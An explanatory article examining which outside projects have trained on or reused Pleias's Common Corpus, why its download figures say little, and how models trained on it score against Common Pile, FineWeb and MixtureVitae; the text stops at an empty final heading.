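# How Other Open Model Builders Have Used and Judged Pleias's Common Corpus

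## What Common Corpus contains and what counts as using it

Common Corpus is a multilingual collection of about two trillion tokens of text, which the Paris company Pleias assembled for training language models. Pleias says all of it is either in the public domain, where no copyright applies, or openly licensed. An open licence, such as the Creative Commons licence CC BY or the MIT licence for software, lets anyone use, change and share a work under its terms. Pleias built the collection to refute a common industry claim that training a large language model requires copyrighted text. How far it succeeds depends a good deal on what people outside Pleias have done with the data. This is hard to establish because "using Common Corpus" can mean anything from downloading a file to training a model on nothing else.

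### Pretraining, tokens and data mixes

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, where a token is usually a word or part of one. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token slightly more likely next time. Training covers billions or trillions of tokens, so developers give the size of a dataset in tokens. Two teams can report somewhat different sizes for the same text because the count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

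Developers usually pretrain on a data mix, a set of sources with a share for each, and the shares often change during training. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, includes a typical table. One set of mathematical text makes up none of the opening stage of 600 billion tokens, 4% of the middle stage of 1.5 trillion and 17% of the final stage of 400 billion. Its total is 128 billion of 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 5%, so quoting only the 17% would greatly overstate its share of the training data.

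Size also limits what a developer can do with Common Corpus alone. In *Common Corpus*, the paper describing the dataset, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) put the training data of well-documented recent models at 14 to 36 trillion tokens, or 7 to 18 times the dataset's two trillion. They accept that the collection, used by itself, suits models of limited size. Anyone building a larger model will have to add other data or repeat the same text many times.

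### How the collection grew

Pleias released a first version of Common Corpus in March 2024, with support from a French state start-up backed by the Ministry of Culture. It held 500 billion words, all in the public domain and from libraries and other cultural heritage institutions. Pleias' announcement, *Releasing Common Corpus*, lists 180 billion words in English, 110 billion in French and 30 billion in German.

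According to Pleias' *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (2024), the November 2024 version had 2,003,039,184,047 tokens and added government documents, scientific papers, computer code and some web text to the old books and newspapers. The March release's figure of 500 billion counts words, not tokens. At about 1.6 tokens per word, the later ratio for the heritage texts, that release would have had about 800 billion tokens, so the corpus grew about two and a half times rather than fourfold.

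The paper followed in June 2025, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it for an oral presentation in 2026. In early 2026 Pleias released version 2.5 of Common Corpus, with 2.27 trillion tokens and new sources from outside the West.

The collection's composition changed more than its size between November 2024 and the June 2025 paper. The total fell slightly to 1,998,647,168,282 tokens. Web text fell from 132 billion tokens to 73 billion and code from 335 billion to 283 billion, while science rose from 222 billion to 281 billion. Dutch text fell from 29 billion tokens to 8 billion. So when a developer reports training on "Common Corpus" without giving a version or date, it is not entirely clear which text they used.

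### What is in it

The counts below come from the June 2025 paper; the shares are worked out from them.

| Collection | Contents | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | Digitised books and newspapers out of copyright | 886.0 | 44.3% |
| Open Government | Legal, administrative and financial documents | 407.1 | 20.4% |
| Open Code | Permissively licensed code from GitHub | 283.2 | 14.2% |
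| Open Science | Research papers, theses and similar documents | 281.2 | 14.1% |
| Open Web | Wikipedia, Wikisource, Stack Exchange, YouTube transcripts | 73.2 | 3.7% |
| Open Semantic | Facts from the database Wikidata, written out as text | 68.0 | 3.4% |

English accounts for 48.5% of the tokens, French for 13.8% and German for 5.6%. The language counts appear to exclude code, since the fifty largest languages total only about 1.6 trillion tokens. If so, English makes up around 56% of the non-code tokens.

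Public-domain works supply 57.0% of the tokens, and more than three quarters of those are in Open Culture. Much of that collection is old. For Spanish and Dutch books, and for several smaller languages, Pleias kept only titles published before 1884, a cut-off meant to guarantee that the author had been dead for 70 years. Common Corpus therefore contains a lot of text from nineteenth-century newspapers and relatively little from the ordinary modern web. Langlais and colleagues checked the thousand largest domains in FineWeb, Hugging Face's large dataset of filtered web pages, and found an overlap of less than 2% of pages. This difference gives developers a reason to add Common Corpus to a web-based mix, but it also makes it uncertain how well Common Corpus works on its own.

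Older texts also contain errors, because libraries turn scanned pages into text by optical character recognition (OCR), which misreads worn type. Pleias ran one of its checking tools on an issue of a French newspaper from 1793 and got a quality rate of 59%, while the French National Library's estimate was 85%. The two figures measure different things, one recognisable strings of text and the other valid words, but the gap helps explain why Pleias wrote software to repair such pages.

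It is less clear how much of the text is duplicated. The conference version of *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) reports a negligible rate of duplicates and suggests that large institutions have good reason not to digitise the same text twice. *Under the Influence* (2026), an outside study of methods for estimating which training texts shaped a model's output, parsed 10.1 billion words of Common Corpus and kept only 53% of them after deduplication. That sample is about 1% of the collection, and the result depends on how strictly one defines a duplicate, so the figure can't be reliably extended to the whole. Still, the collection may contain noticeably less distinct text than its two trillion tokens suggest.

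Several parts of Common Corpus are available under their own names, and outside developers often use one of these instead of the full set. French-PD is the public-domain French portion of Open Culture. It contains 289,000 books and nearly three million newspaper and periodical issues from the French National Library, about 85 billion words before final filtering. The OCR-corrected texts are heritage and government documents that Pleias processed with OCRonos, a language model it trained to correct scanning errors. Pleias acknowledges that OCRonos may rewrite the text on badly damaged pages instead of correcting it.

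YouTube Commons consists of transcripts of videos that their uploaders placed under CC BY. The separate dataset clearly differs from the part included in Common Corpus. According to the documentation of Oumi, an open-source toolkit for training models, YouTube Commons has nearly 45 billion words, including machine translations into several languages. Common Corpus's entire Open Web collection, including Wikipedia, has only 33 billion words, and Langlais and colleagues state that the data in Common Corpus was never machine-translated. Someone who trains on YouTube Commons is therefore using a Pleias dataset, but much of its text cannot be in Common Corpus.

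### Four kinds of uptake

In their June 2025 paper, Langlais and colleagues counted seven European models trained on "at least some part" of Common Corpus. At least three were Pleias's own. The phrase covers very different amounts of text, and it helps to separate four kinds of use because they support different conclusions.

Someone counts as using Common Corpus if their own description of their training or experiments includes it as data. A download or citation alone shows only interest. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a paper on choosing models for research, does not count because it only mentions Common Corpus in a survey of training sets, as a collection "purportedly free of copyrighted works".

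Partial use is training on some of Common Corpus, usually as one entry in a larger mix. The evidence for it is a line in the developer's data table that names the dataset or one of its subsets, preferably with a token count that shows its share of the mix. If 2% of a mix came from Common Corpus, a good benchmark score is mostly evidence about the other 98%. *Under the Influence* is harder to classify because the researchers trained models on their Common Corpus sample separately from a Wikipedia corpus. It still counts as partial use because the training text came to 5.7 billion tokens, roughly 0.3% of the collection.

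Exclusive use means pretraining on the whole of Common Corpus and nothing else. Langlais and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Pleias had trained three small models exclusively on Common Corpus. The 2026 version gives more detail on two of them. The model with 1.2 billion parameters was trained on all of Common Corpus, then on three passes through a filtered selection of about one trillion tokens. The model with 350 million parameters was trained only on the filtered selection, so it does not meet the condition of using the whole corpus. Exclusive use gives the most direct evidence on whether Common Corpus is enough by itself. A claim of exclusive use needs a statement from the developer that no other pretraining data was used.

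Indirect use covers the use of Pleias's cleaning tools and of datasets that others have derived from Common Corpus. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, for example, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) combined 36 billion tokens of Dutch text not found in other pretraining collections with much larger amounts of English, code, German and Danish from existing datasets, including Common Corpus. They screened the data from existing datasets again for compliance. A model trained on the resulting corpus will have been trained indirectly on some Common Corpus text, and measuring how much requires tracing the documents back to their sources.

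A developer can use Pleias's tools without using any text from Common Corpus. Pleias has published OCRonos, its OCR checkers, a program that splits broken documents into sections, and Celadon, a classifier that flags toxic passages in historical writing. All of these can be run on an unrelated dataset. Such use reflects well on Pleias's engineering, but it isn't evidence about whether copyright-clean text (public-domain or openly licensed text only) can support a good model. Use of the tools and use of the corpus are easily confused in talks and slides. *Rethinking AI infrastructure after the synthetic turn* (Langlais, 2025) names Nvidia and Anthropic in a short passage on reuse, then immediately credits Pleias's tools with a part in the training of Apertus, an open Swiss model.

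Pleias's newer dataset SYNTH falls outside all four. It consists of about 100 billion tokens of machine-generated text, and its factual content comes almost entirely from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Common Corpus also includes Wikipedia, but that overlap doesn't mean a model trained on SYNTH was trained on Common Corpus.

### Why download figures say little

Pleias's most quotable evidence of uptake is the number of downloads. Langlais put it at more than 700,000 in December 2025 and ranked Common Corpus among the most popular pretraining datasets, with FineWeb and C4, another widely used web dataset. By early 2026 Pleias was citing more than a million. On Pleias's *Common Corpus* page at Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, monthly downloads of the main dataset rose from 21,700 in December 2024 to 119,000 in April 2026, while "likes" from users rose from 196 to 386. Monthly downloads grew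 more than fivefold while likes did not quite double, which raises the possibility that much of the growth came from machines fetching the data repeatedly.

A small number of users could produce a large download total because of how Hugging Face counts downloads. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all files that one internet address requests from a dataset within five minutes count as a single download, and the next request after that window counts as another. The rule also counts HEAD requests, which ask for details about a file without fetching its contents. A program that reads the data over the network all day, as some training software does, could add up to 288 downloads in 24 hours. Seven such programs at separate addresses could pass 700,000 within a year. These figures are the maximum possible under the rule, not an estimate of what happened.

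Download counts can also understate use. A laboratory that downloads the dataset once and trains ten models on it counts as one download. Subsets are counted separately. Pleias' *OpenCulture* page lists about 1,000 downloads for the French books and about 700 for the French newspapers, and a developer who took only those would not appear in the main dataset's figure. Counts for older subsets also mix two methods, because before September 2024 Hugging Face counted calls to its own loading software and ignored files that people downloaded manually.

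Hugging Face's running download totals are not entirely stable. In June 2026, a user of its forum found that the all-time count for one popular model had dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days, and staff replied that this was a known issue (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, 2026). Hugging Face counts model downloads and dataset downloads by different rules, so this case does not show that the Common Corpus figure is wrong.

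A count of distinct downloaders would be more informative. Hugging Face says in *Publisher Analytics* that its ordinary figures are not deduplicated by user. It sells request-level logs with anonymised user and address codes, but only to the organisation that publishes the data. Even those logs would not show what anyone did with the files after downloading them. Langlais acknowledged in the same slides that Pleias does not know the full extent of reuse.

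## Which models and datasets have used Common Corpus

The "Impact" section of Langlais and colleagues' June 2025 paper lists the outside work they know of that draws on Common Corpus. They count seven European language models, three of them Pleias's own. The outside models they name include Salamandra, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), and Lucie 7B, from the French software company LINAGORA and its partners. Salamandra comes in three sizes, so the seven may be three Salamandras, one Lucie and three Pleias models. If so, the four outside models come from only two developers.

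Both developers have published lists of their training data. BSC's list clearly supports the claim, while LINAGORA's supports it only in part.

### Salamandra and ALIA-40b

BSC trained Salamandra, a family of models with 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters, from scratch on 35 European languages and computer code. Its priority was the languages of Spain, and it counted Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque text twice. *Salamandra Technical Report* (Gonzalez-Agirre, Pàmies and colleagues, 2025) lists "French Public Domain Books" and "French Public Domain Newspapers" among the data sources. These are the two halves of Pleias's French-PD.

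Salamandra's list of data sources does not include Common Corpus itself. BSC gathered the data between April 2023 and April 2024, before Pleias released the two-trillion-token version in November 2024. Salamandra therefore provides no evidence about the government, science and code collections that Pleias added later.

ALIA-40b appears to be BSC's largest Salamandra model under a new name, since both are listed with exactly 40,433,885,184 parameters. According to the *ALIA-40b Model Card*, French-PD makes up 3.59% of the training tokens, making it the fifth-largest source after two web collections, a code dataset and FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb. BSC puts the whole corpus at 2.68 trillion tokens, so French-PD accounts for about 96 billion.

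That number is a little uncertain. BSC trained the model in two main phases, first making 1.6 passes over 2.4 trillion tokens. It then replaced a web collection called Colossal OSCAR with FineWeb-Edu and made two passes over the resulting 2.68 trillion tokens. The published shares are meant to describe the second phase, but they still list Colossal OSCAR at 53% of the tokens. If they describe the first phase instead, French-PD had about 86 billion tokens.

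French-PD made up 3.59% of the tokens in the Salamandra corpus, and French as a whole made up 6.6% of the words, which suggests that French-PD supplied about half of the French text. This is a rough estimate because tokens and words are different units and the two figures may describe different versions of the corpus. Still, Salamandra probably learned much of its French from old books and newspapers.

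BSC also ran every source except Colossal OSCAR through its own cleaning software, which removes exact duplicates and scores each document's quality between 0 and 1. It kept only documents that scored above 0.8.

Salamandra's use of part of Common Corpus is well documented, but BSC would have had to train a second model without French-PD to see what that data contributed.

### Lucie 7B

Lucie is a seven-billion-parameter model trained on roughly equal amounts of French and English. Langlais and colleagues say its training data includes cultural and administrative French sources from Common Corpus. This claim is fairly well supported for the cultural sources but not for the administrative ones.

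*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of public-domain text from Gallica, the French National Library's digital collection. The newspapers and periodicals contain 121.6 billion tokens and the books 25.2 billion. Together they make up 6.3% of the 2.31 trillion tokens in the raw dataset and about 16% of its French text. In the main phase of training, the team used the newspapers and periodicals once and the books twice, so Gallica text supplied about 172 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the total for that phase.

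It is unclear whether this text came from Pleias. The Lucie team attributes both sets to unnamed "OpenLLM partners", OpenLLM-France being the community behind the model, and adds that "a version is also published" on Pleias's pages. They trace the text to Gallicagram, a separate research tool built on Gallica. The sizes are very close to those of French-PD. Lucie has 278,000 books, 3.2 million newspaper and periodical documents and 82.6 billion words, compared with Pleias's 289,000 books, nearly three million issues and about 85 billion words. Both probably come from the same collection. Langlais and colleagues are right about the cultural sources if the unnamed partner was Pleias; otherwise, Lucie and Common Corpus only share a source.

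Gouvert and colleagues again credit OpenLLM partners for the two administrative sources, but the published version they point to belongs to a different Hugging Face user. These sets of legal and government documents hold only 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the raw data.

The other overlaps between Lucie and Common Corpus are not signs of borrowing. Both took code from The Stack, a large collection of permissively licensed software, and Stack Exchange text from The Pile, an older English dataset. Lucie's YouTube subtitles came from a collection that LINAGORA and a partner made in 2022.

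The Lucie team first split the Gallica documents into chunks and kept those that a language detector recognised as French and that had a moderate perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and it tends to rise when scanning errors have garbled the words. For the phase that trained Lucie to handle longer inputs, where whole books are useful, the team later switched to a stricter rule and kept only documents with an OCR quality score of at least 90 out of 100. In the main phase, they trained on Wikipedia three times but on the newspapers only once, because the newspapers were of lower quality.

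The team had hoped to avoid general web text, partly out of respect for copyright, but used it because they could not find enough text, or enough variety, elsewhere. The final dataset contains about five times as much French web text as Gallica material. So even developers who wanted public-domain French, and had most of what was available, considered it insufficient by itself.

### Prelude 9B and other later work

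OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that the European Union co-funds, released Prelude 9B in 2026. The model has nine billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Common Corpus seems like a natural fit for the consortium, which publishes its training data and wants to cover all the official EU languages.

OpenEuroLLM's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, lists nine sources, and Common Corpus is not among them. DCLM, Nemotron-CC and HPLT 3.0 are filtered web text, and FinePDFs is text from PDF files. Starcoder supplies code, MegaMath and FineMath supply mathematics, and MultiSynt/MT supplies machine translations. The ninth, Olmo-mix, is itself a mixture of sources. The consortium also publishes a fuller breakdown by source and language, so a minor contribution from Common Corpus is possible.

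OpenEuroLLM left Common Corpus out of its mix. According to its project page, *Prelude*, about 20% of the mix, or around two trillion tokens, is in languages other than English. Common Corpus has over 600 billion tokens of non-English text, so on size alone it could have supplied close to a third of that. OpenEuroLLM gives no reason for its choice. The consortium may have been concerned about the age of the text, or it may have preferred datasets that cover its 36 languages more evenly.

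Two other recent projects, *GPT-NL Public Corpus* and *Under the Influence*, name Common Corpus as a dataset they used, but neither shows that a developer of a large general-purpose model has adopted the whole corpus.

### Speech recognition

Among Pleias's datasets, outside interest is best documented for French-PD, followed by YouTube Commons. The two clearest cases for YouTube Commons come from one team at Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute.

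In *MOSEL*, Gaido, Papi and colleagues (2024) surveyed speech recordings that anyone could legally use to train an open speech model for the 24 official EU languages. They found 950,000 hours in 18 datasets, and YouTube Commons accounts for about 447,000 of them, or 47%. YouTube Commons passed a stricter licence test than the one Pleias applies to Common Corpus as a whole, because *MOSEL* excludes "share-alike" licences, which Pleias accepts. These licences require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms.

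They were much less impressed with the quality. When they checked videos by hand, they found some with no speech, such as ones containing only music. The language labels and transcripts were often wrong, and each transcript covered a whole video and was not divided into sentences. They concluded that the dataset needed more checking and processing before anyone could train on it effectively.

The team then used about 25,500 hours of GPU time to transcribe 441,000 hours of other recordings automatically, leaving out YouTube Commons because of these problems. They also trained a small speech recogniser for Maltese as a demonstration, again without YouTube Commons, which has no Maltese in their inventory. MOSEL therefore only lists Pleias's data and gives a fairly critical assessment of it.

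A year later the same group did train on it. FAMA is a pair of models that transcribe English and Italian speech and translate between the two languages. *FAMA* (Papi, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) used 14,200 hours of English and 1,828 hours of Italian from YouTube Commons, about 10.5% of its 152,363 hours of training audio. The group removed music and other non-speech sounds, cut the recordings into segments of around 16 seconds, and transcribed them with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model.

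The MOSEL figures imply that YouTube Commons has at least 370,000 hours of English audio, of which FAMA used less than 4%. Papi and colleagues do not say whether the rest failed their cleaning steps or they only wanted a sample. More than half of FAMA's audio came from the recordings they had transcribed for MOSEL, but those exclude YouTube Commons, so they added no more of its audio.

Common Corpus contains only the transcripts from YouTube Commons, whereas the FAMA team used the audio and made new transcripts. Going by the team's description, FAMA learned from none of the text in Common Corpus, which also weakens the case for counting it as a user. Pleias did provide a useful service by giving the team a large list of videos under a licence they could accept. The larger FAMA model transcribes more accurately than the Whisper model closest to it in size, but YouTube Commons can't explain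 much of that advantage because 90% of the audio came from elsewhere.

Langlais and colleagues also count FineVideo, a video dataset from Hugging Face, as a product of YouTube Commons. This is Pleias's own claim, but it is plausible because someone building such a dataset would need a list of openly licensed videos. As with FAMA, the videos would have been more useful than the text that went into Common Corpus.

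### Nvidia, Anthropic and other companies

The evidence is thinnest for Pleias's best-known claimed users. Langlais and colleagues name NeKo as a user, an Nvidia model that corrects mistakes in the output of other systems, such as speech recognisers and OCR software. Pleias's OCR-corrected texts would be the obvious training data for this. If Nvidia used them, it trained NeKo on a narrow correction task, which is rather different from pretraining a general language model on Pleias's data.

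In his December 2025 slides, Langlais also lists Parakeet, Nvidia's family of speech recognition models, without naming a dataset or giving a number of hours. Since these are speech models, he is probably referring to YouTube Commons, in which case the caveat about FAMA applies again. Pleias is the only source here for both Nvidia claims, and neither concerns one of Nvidia's general-purpose language models.

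Anthropic used Common Corpus for feature visualization, a step in interpreting a model that has already been trained. The slides refer to "Circuit Transformers", apparently a slip for *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 Anthropic paper on how language models work internally. The method breaks a model's internal activity into "features", patterns that become active in response to particular content. To work out what a feature represents, researchers run a lot of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly. If all of these are about legal contracts, for example, the feature probably has something to do with contracts.

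Reading text in this way does not change the model's parameters, so it is not evidence that Anthropic trained Claude on Common Corpus. Researchers who want to show readers the passages that activate a feature are better off with text they can freely republish. But text that was useless for pretraining would work about as well, so this use is weak evidence of the data's quality.

Pleias has also named IBM, the Chinese AI company StepFun and the search software company Elastic as users, but it is the only source for these claims. A company named as a user may have trained a product on the data, run one experiment or tested some software with it.

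### Reuse of Pleias's tools

Langlais says Pleias's open tools were "instrumental" in two other projects: Harvard's initiative to turn its library's public-domain books into training data, and the Swiss model Apertus. He does not say which tools the projects used or for what, and his claims do not imply that either project used text from Common Corpus.

For Harvard, the most likely candidates are Pleias's two published programs for checking scanned text. OCRoscope looks for short stretches of text that language-detection software cannot recognise. It is fast and handles at least 80 languages. OCRerror, a 400-million-parameter language model, labels individual errors, which makes it more accurate but slower. A library with a very large number of scanned pages would have good reason to start with OCRoscope. Celadon seems a better guess for Apertus, because every developer has to deal with toxic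 text and few have scanned books to repair.

### Evidence for each user

| User | Part used | Kind of use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salamandra and ALIA-40b (BSC) | French-PD; 3.59% of tokens, roughly 86–96 billion | Partial: pretraining | Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues; *ALIA-40b Model Card* |
| Lucie 7B (LINAGORA and partners) | Gallica books and newspapers; 147 billion tokens, 6.3% of raw data | Partial: pretraining, if the text came from Pleias | Gouvert and colleagues |
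| Prelude 9B | Not among the nine named sources | No use shown | OpenEuroLLM |
| *GPT-NL Public Corpus* | Some of its non-Dutch text | Derived dataset | van Oort and colleagues |
| *Under the Influence* | Sample of 5.7 billion tokens | Partial: research models | The study itself |
| MOSEL | YouTube Commons; 447,000 of 950,000 hours | Listed in a catalogue, not used for training | Gaido and colleagues |
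| FAMA | YouTube Commons audio; 16,028 hours, 10.5% | Speech training, without Pleias's transcripts | Papi and colleagues |
| FineVideo (Hugging Face) | YouTube Commons | Derived video dataset | Pleias's claim: Langlais and colleagues |
| NeKo (Nvidia) | Probably OCR-corrected texts | Training to correct errors | Pleias's claim: Langlais and colleagues |
| Parakeet (Nvidia) | Probably YouTube Commons | Speech training | Pleias's claim: Langlais |
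| *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic) | Example passages | Feature visualization, not model training | Langlais and colleagues |
| IBM, StepFun, Elastic | Unspecified | Unspecified | Pleias's claim |
| Harvard's book dataset, Apertus | Tools only | Indirect: data processing | Pleias's claim: Langlais |

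## How Common Corpus performs against Common Pile, FineWeb and other datasets

At least two research groups have compared Common Corpus with other datasets by training otherwise identical models on each and giving the models the same tests. Common Corpus did poorly in both comparisons. Such controlled comparisons are better evidence of how well it works than a list of its users, because developers may pick a dataset for its licence or its languages.

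### What the datasets have in common

The closest alternative to Common Corpus is Common Pile, an English-focused collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from EleutherAI, the University of Toronto and others. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) gives its size as 7.6 TB, compared with 7.4 TB for Common Corpus. Both contain code from The Stack, US patent documents, American court decisions, Stack Exchange posts, Wikipedia and books from the Library of Congress. Common Pile also has openly licensed web pages, which Pleias has so far only listed as future work. Common Corpus has old newspapers and far more text in languages other than English.

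Kandpal and colleagues say that Common Corpus contains significantly less English text than the Common Pile. This seems doubtful unless code counts as English. Code makes up 63% of the raw Common Pile, leaving about 2.8 TB of other text, or roughly 700 billion tokens at the four bytes per token that their tables imply. Langlais and colleagues count 969 billion English tokens in Common Corpus. The two teams used different tokenizers, but a shortage of English is unlikely to be the problem.

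FineWeb is much less similar to Common Corpus. Pleias checked its largest domains and found few shared pages, and less than 1% of the domain names matched. Even text from a shared source can differ, because Pleias concentrated on PDFs while web crawlers mostly save ordinary pages. For example, Common Corpus may have the full text of a scientific paper while FineWeb has only the abstract.

Common Corpus's low overlap with FineWeb is the main reason to think it could improve a web-based mix even if it is weak on its own. A model trained on a trillion tokens of web pages probably gains little from a few billion more, and it might gain more from court decisions or complete research papers, which are rare in its training data. But low overlap doesn't show that the text is useful for training, since random characters wouldn't overlap with FineWeb either.

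### The Common Pile team's comparison

Kandpal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each dataset. They used the same architecture and tokenizer for every model and took their settings almost unchanged from FineWeb's developers. They used a filtered and reweighted version of Common Pile, called the Comma dataset. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

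| Benchmark | What it tests | Common Corpus | Comma | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 34.2 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 27.0 | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| HellaSwag | What happens next in everyday situations | 33.6 | 39.9 | 48.2 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 30.2 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| PIQA | Practical physical tasks | 61.0 | 65.8 | 73.4 |
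| SocialIQA | People's motives and reactions | 37.7 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Mean of the seven | | 35.7 | 39.2 | 42.4 |

The published averages, 37.6 for Common Corpus and 40.8 for Comma, are one to two points higher than these means but give the same ranking. They may still include WinoGrande, a benchmark the team said it had left out.

Comma beat Common Corpus on all seven benchmarks, by 1.7 to 6.3 points. Common Corpus did slightly better on average than two other openly licensed datasets, Open License Corpus (35.3) and KL3M (34.2), which is mostly government documents. It did worse than The Pile (38.0) and OSCAR (39.4), a lightly filtered web dataset.

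Comma includes some question-and-answer data that resembles benchmark questions. To see whether this gave it an unfair advantage, the team trained another model without that data. That model still beat the one trained on Common Corpus on every test.

The way Common Pile was prepared complicates the comparison more seriously. The team cut it from 7.6 TB to 1.8 TB by removing most of the code, along with non-English text, duplicates and badly scanned documents. They then trained a separate model on each of the larger sources and used its benchmark scores to help decide how much of that source to include. They repeated one large set of research papers six times and used only a quarter of the patents, which fell from 36% of the filtered text to 4% of the mix. They used the same benchmarks in the final comparison, which gave Comma a considerable advantage.

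In their account of the experiment, they don't describe any similar treatment of Common Corpus or say whether they sampled the whole collection or just the English part. If they sampled the whole collection, only about half of the training text would have been in English, even though all the tests were in English.

### A second comparison, using only English text

*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025; updated October 2026) compares nine datasets at four model sizes, from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The team used only the English part of Common Corpus, which removes the uncertainty about language. They trained each model in the main comparison on 300 billion tokens, more than ten times as many as in the Common Pile team's test.

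Common Corpus came last at every size. These are the scores for the largest models, again as percentages:

| Benchmark | Common Corpus (English) | Comma-0.1 | MixtureVitae | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 71 | 71 | 72 | 82 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a fiction passage) | 49 | 54 | 49 | 56 |
| OpenBookQA | 31 | 33 | 36 | 42 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 56 | 60 | 59 | 62 |
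| MMLU | 25 | 27 | 39 | 26 |
| ARC-Challenge | 32 | 36 | 41 | 48 |
| ARC-Easy | 61 | 63 | 72 | 77 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a text) | 62 | 62 | 73 | 65 |
| CommonsenseQA | 19 | 21 | 49 | 21 |
| HellaSwag | 45 | 53 | 55 | 67 |
| PIQA | 66 | 71 | 71 | 77 |
| Average | 47 | 50 | 56 | 57 |

Common Corpus tied with Comma on two benchmarks and trailed on the other nine. The average gap was about 3 points, close to the 3.5 in the first study, even though all the training text was in English. That suggests non-English text wasn't the main reason for the gap in the first study, although the two studies used different benchmarks and training lengths.

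Some of these tests barely distinguish between datasets. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU and 20% on CommonsenseQA, and even FineWeb-Edu does little better. The gaps are much clearer on HellaSwag, where Common Corpus is 22 points behind FineWeb-Edu, and on the two ARC tests, where it is 16 points behind.

Nezhurina and colleagues mention no preparation of Common Corpus beyond selecting the English text, while Comma had already been fully filtered. Pleias trained its own models mostly on a filtered selection of Common Corpus, so the version in this test may have been less clean than the one Pleias would choose.

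The training settings could also have favoured web text. The team tuned them on FineWeb-Edu and another web dataset, C4, then used them for every dataset. They acknowledge that the settings may suit those two better than the others. This might explain part of the gap with FineWeb-Edu, but it doesn't obviously explain why Common Corpus performed worse than Comma, since the team didn't tune the settings on Comma either.

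These results give developers who want a single ready-made English dataset for a small model a good reason to choose something other than Common Corpus. It is harder to tell whether its underlying texts are worse than Common Pile's. Testing that would require filtering and reweighting Common Corpus with the same care, then running the comparison again.

### MixtureVitae

MixtureVitae, the third openly licensed dataset in that comparison, almost matched FineWeb-Edu. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) describes a 211-billion-token dataset that combines openly licensed text with a lot of machine-generated material, including maths problems, coding exercises and instructions with answers. Some of its text comes from Pleias's YouTube Commons. Its licensing standard is looser than Common Corpus's because it also includes government web pages without a clear open licence, for which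 the team relies partly on fair use.

Its high average comes largely from MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where training on instruction-like text seems to raise scores. Without those two benchmarks, FineWeb-Edu leads 64 to 59, with Comma at 56 and Common Corpus at 53.

The differences are much larger in maths and programming. Nguyen and colleagues trained models of the same size on each dataset, using the same procedure, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. MixtureVitae scored 53%, Comma 6% and Common Corpus 2%. On MBPP, which asks for short Python programs, the scores were 38%, 22% and 5%. Common Corpus did slightly better on MBPP than web datasets, which scored between 0% and 1% after the same amount of training.

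Comma scored four times as high in programming even though code from The Stack makes up 13% of its mix, about the same as the 14% of code in Common Corpus. One possible reason is that the Common Pile team kept only code that a classifier judged educational and well documented.

MixtureVitae's success in maths depended on its instruction data. In a shorter test, removing the instruction and maths material reduced its GSM8K score from 47% to 3%. This suggests that Common Corpus's low maths scores are due more to the kinds of text it contains than to their licences. Several people worked on both MixtureVitae and *open-sci-ref-0.02*, so the two papers are not independent evidence for MixtureVitae. These researchers had less obvious reason to favour Comma over Common Corpus.

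### Why Common Corpus might score poorly

Neither study isolated the cause of the low scores. What follows is an explanation that fits the results, not a finding.

The English part of Common Corpus is unusual training data for a modern language model. According to Pleias's list of sources, about 480 billion of its 969 billion tokens come from old books and newspapers, and another 200 billion come from US patent office documents. Together, these sources make up around 70% of the tokens, whereas patents and old books make up about 6% of the Comma mix.

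Subject matter may explain why Common Corpus trails FineWeb-Edu by 22 points on HellaSwag but only 7 on LAMBADA, where the model has to finish a passage of fiction. HellaSwag tests everyday situations, and the nineteenth-century newspapers in Common Corpus contain little about them. Kandpal and colleagues cite research which found that HellaSwag scores depend most on coverage of topics such as hobbies and sports and on formats such as personal blogs and tutorials.

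Scanning errors could make this worse. If a page has "tbe" instead of "the", the model learns to predict a mistake, which doesn't help it in the tests. Misspelt words also tend to split into more tokens, so a fixed number of tokens covers less text. *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models* (2022) notes that modern models usually overcome such noise because they train on so much data, but that it can still be a problem. The Common Pile team removed documents with many scanning errors, while Pleias relied more on correcting them. Together with Common Pile's other filters, these removals cut one set of books published before 1929 by 37% and the Library of Congress books by about a quarter.

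Legal documents and patents pose a different problem in that they repeat the same stock phrases. Once a model has learned the standard wording of a patent claim, it probably gains little from seeing it many more times.

The best evidence for this explanation is how the Common Pile team chose its mix. After training models on individual sources, the team used only a quarter of the available Library of Congress books, patents and US government publications. Common Corpus contains books from the same Library of Congress collection. But the team kept its other pre-1929 books at full weight, so it doesn't seem to have considered all old text equally poor.

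### Value in a mix and in other languages

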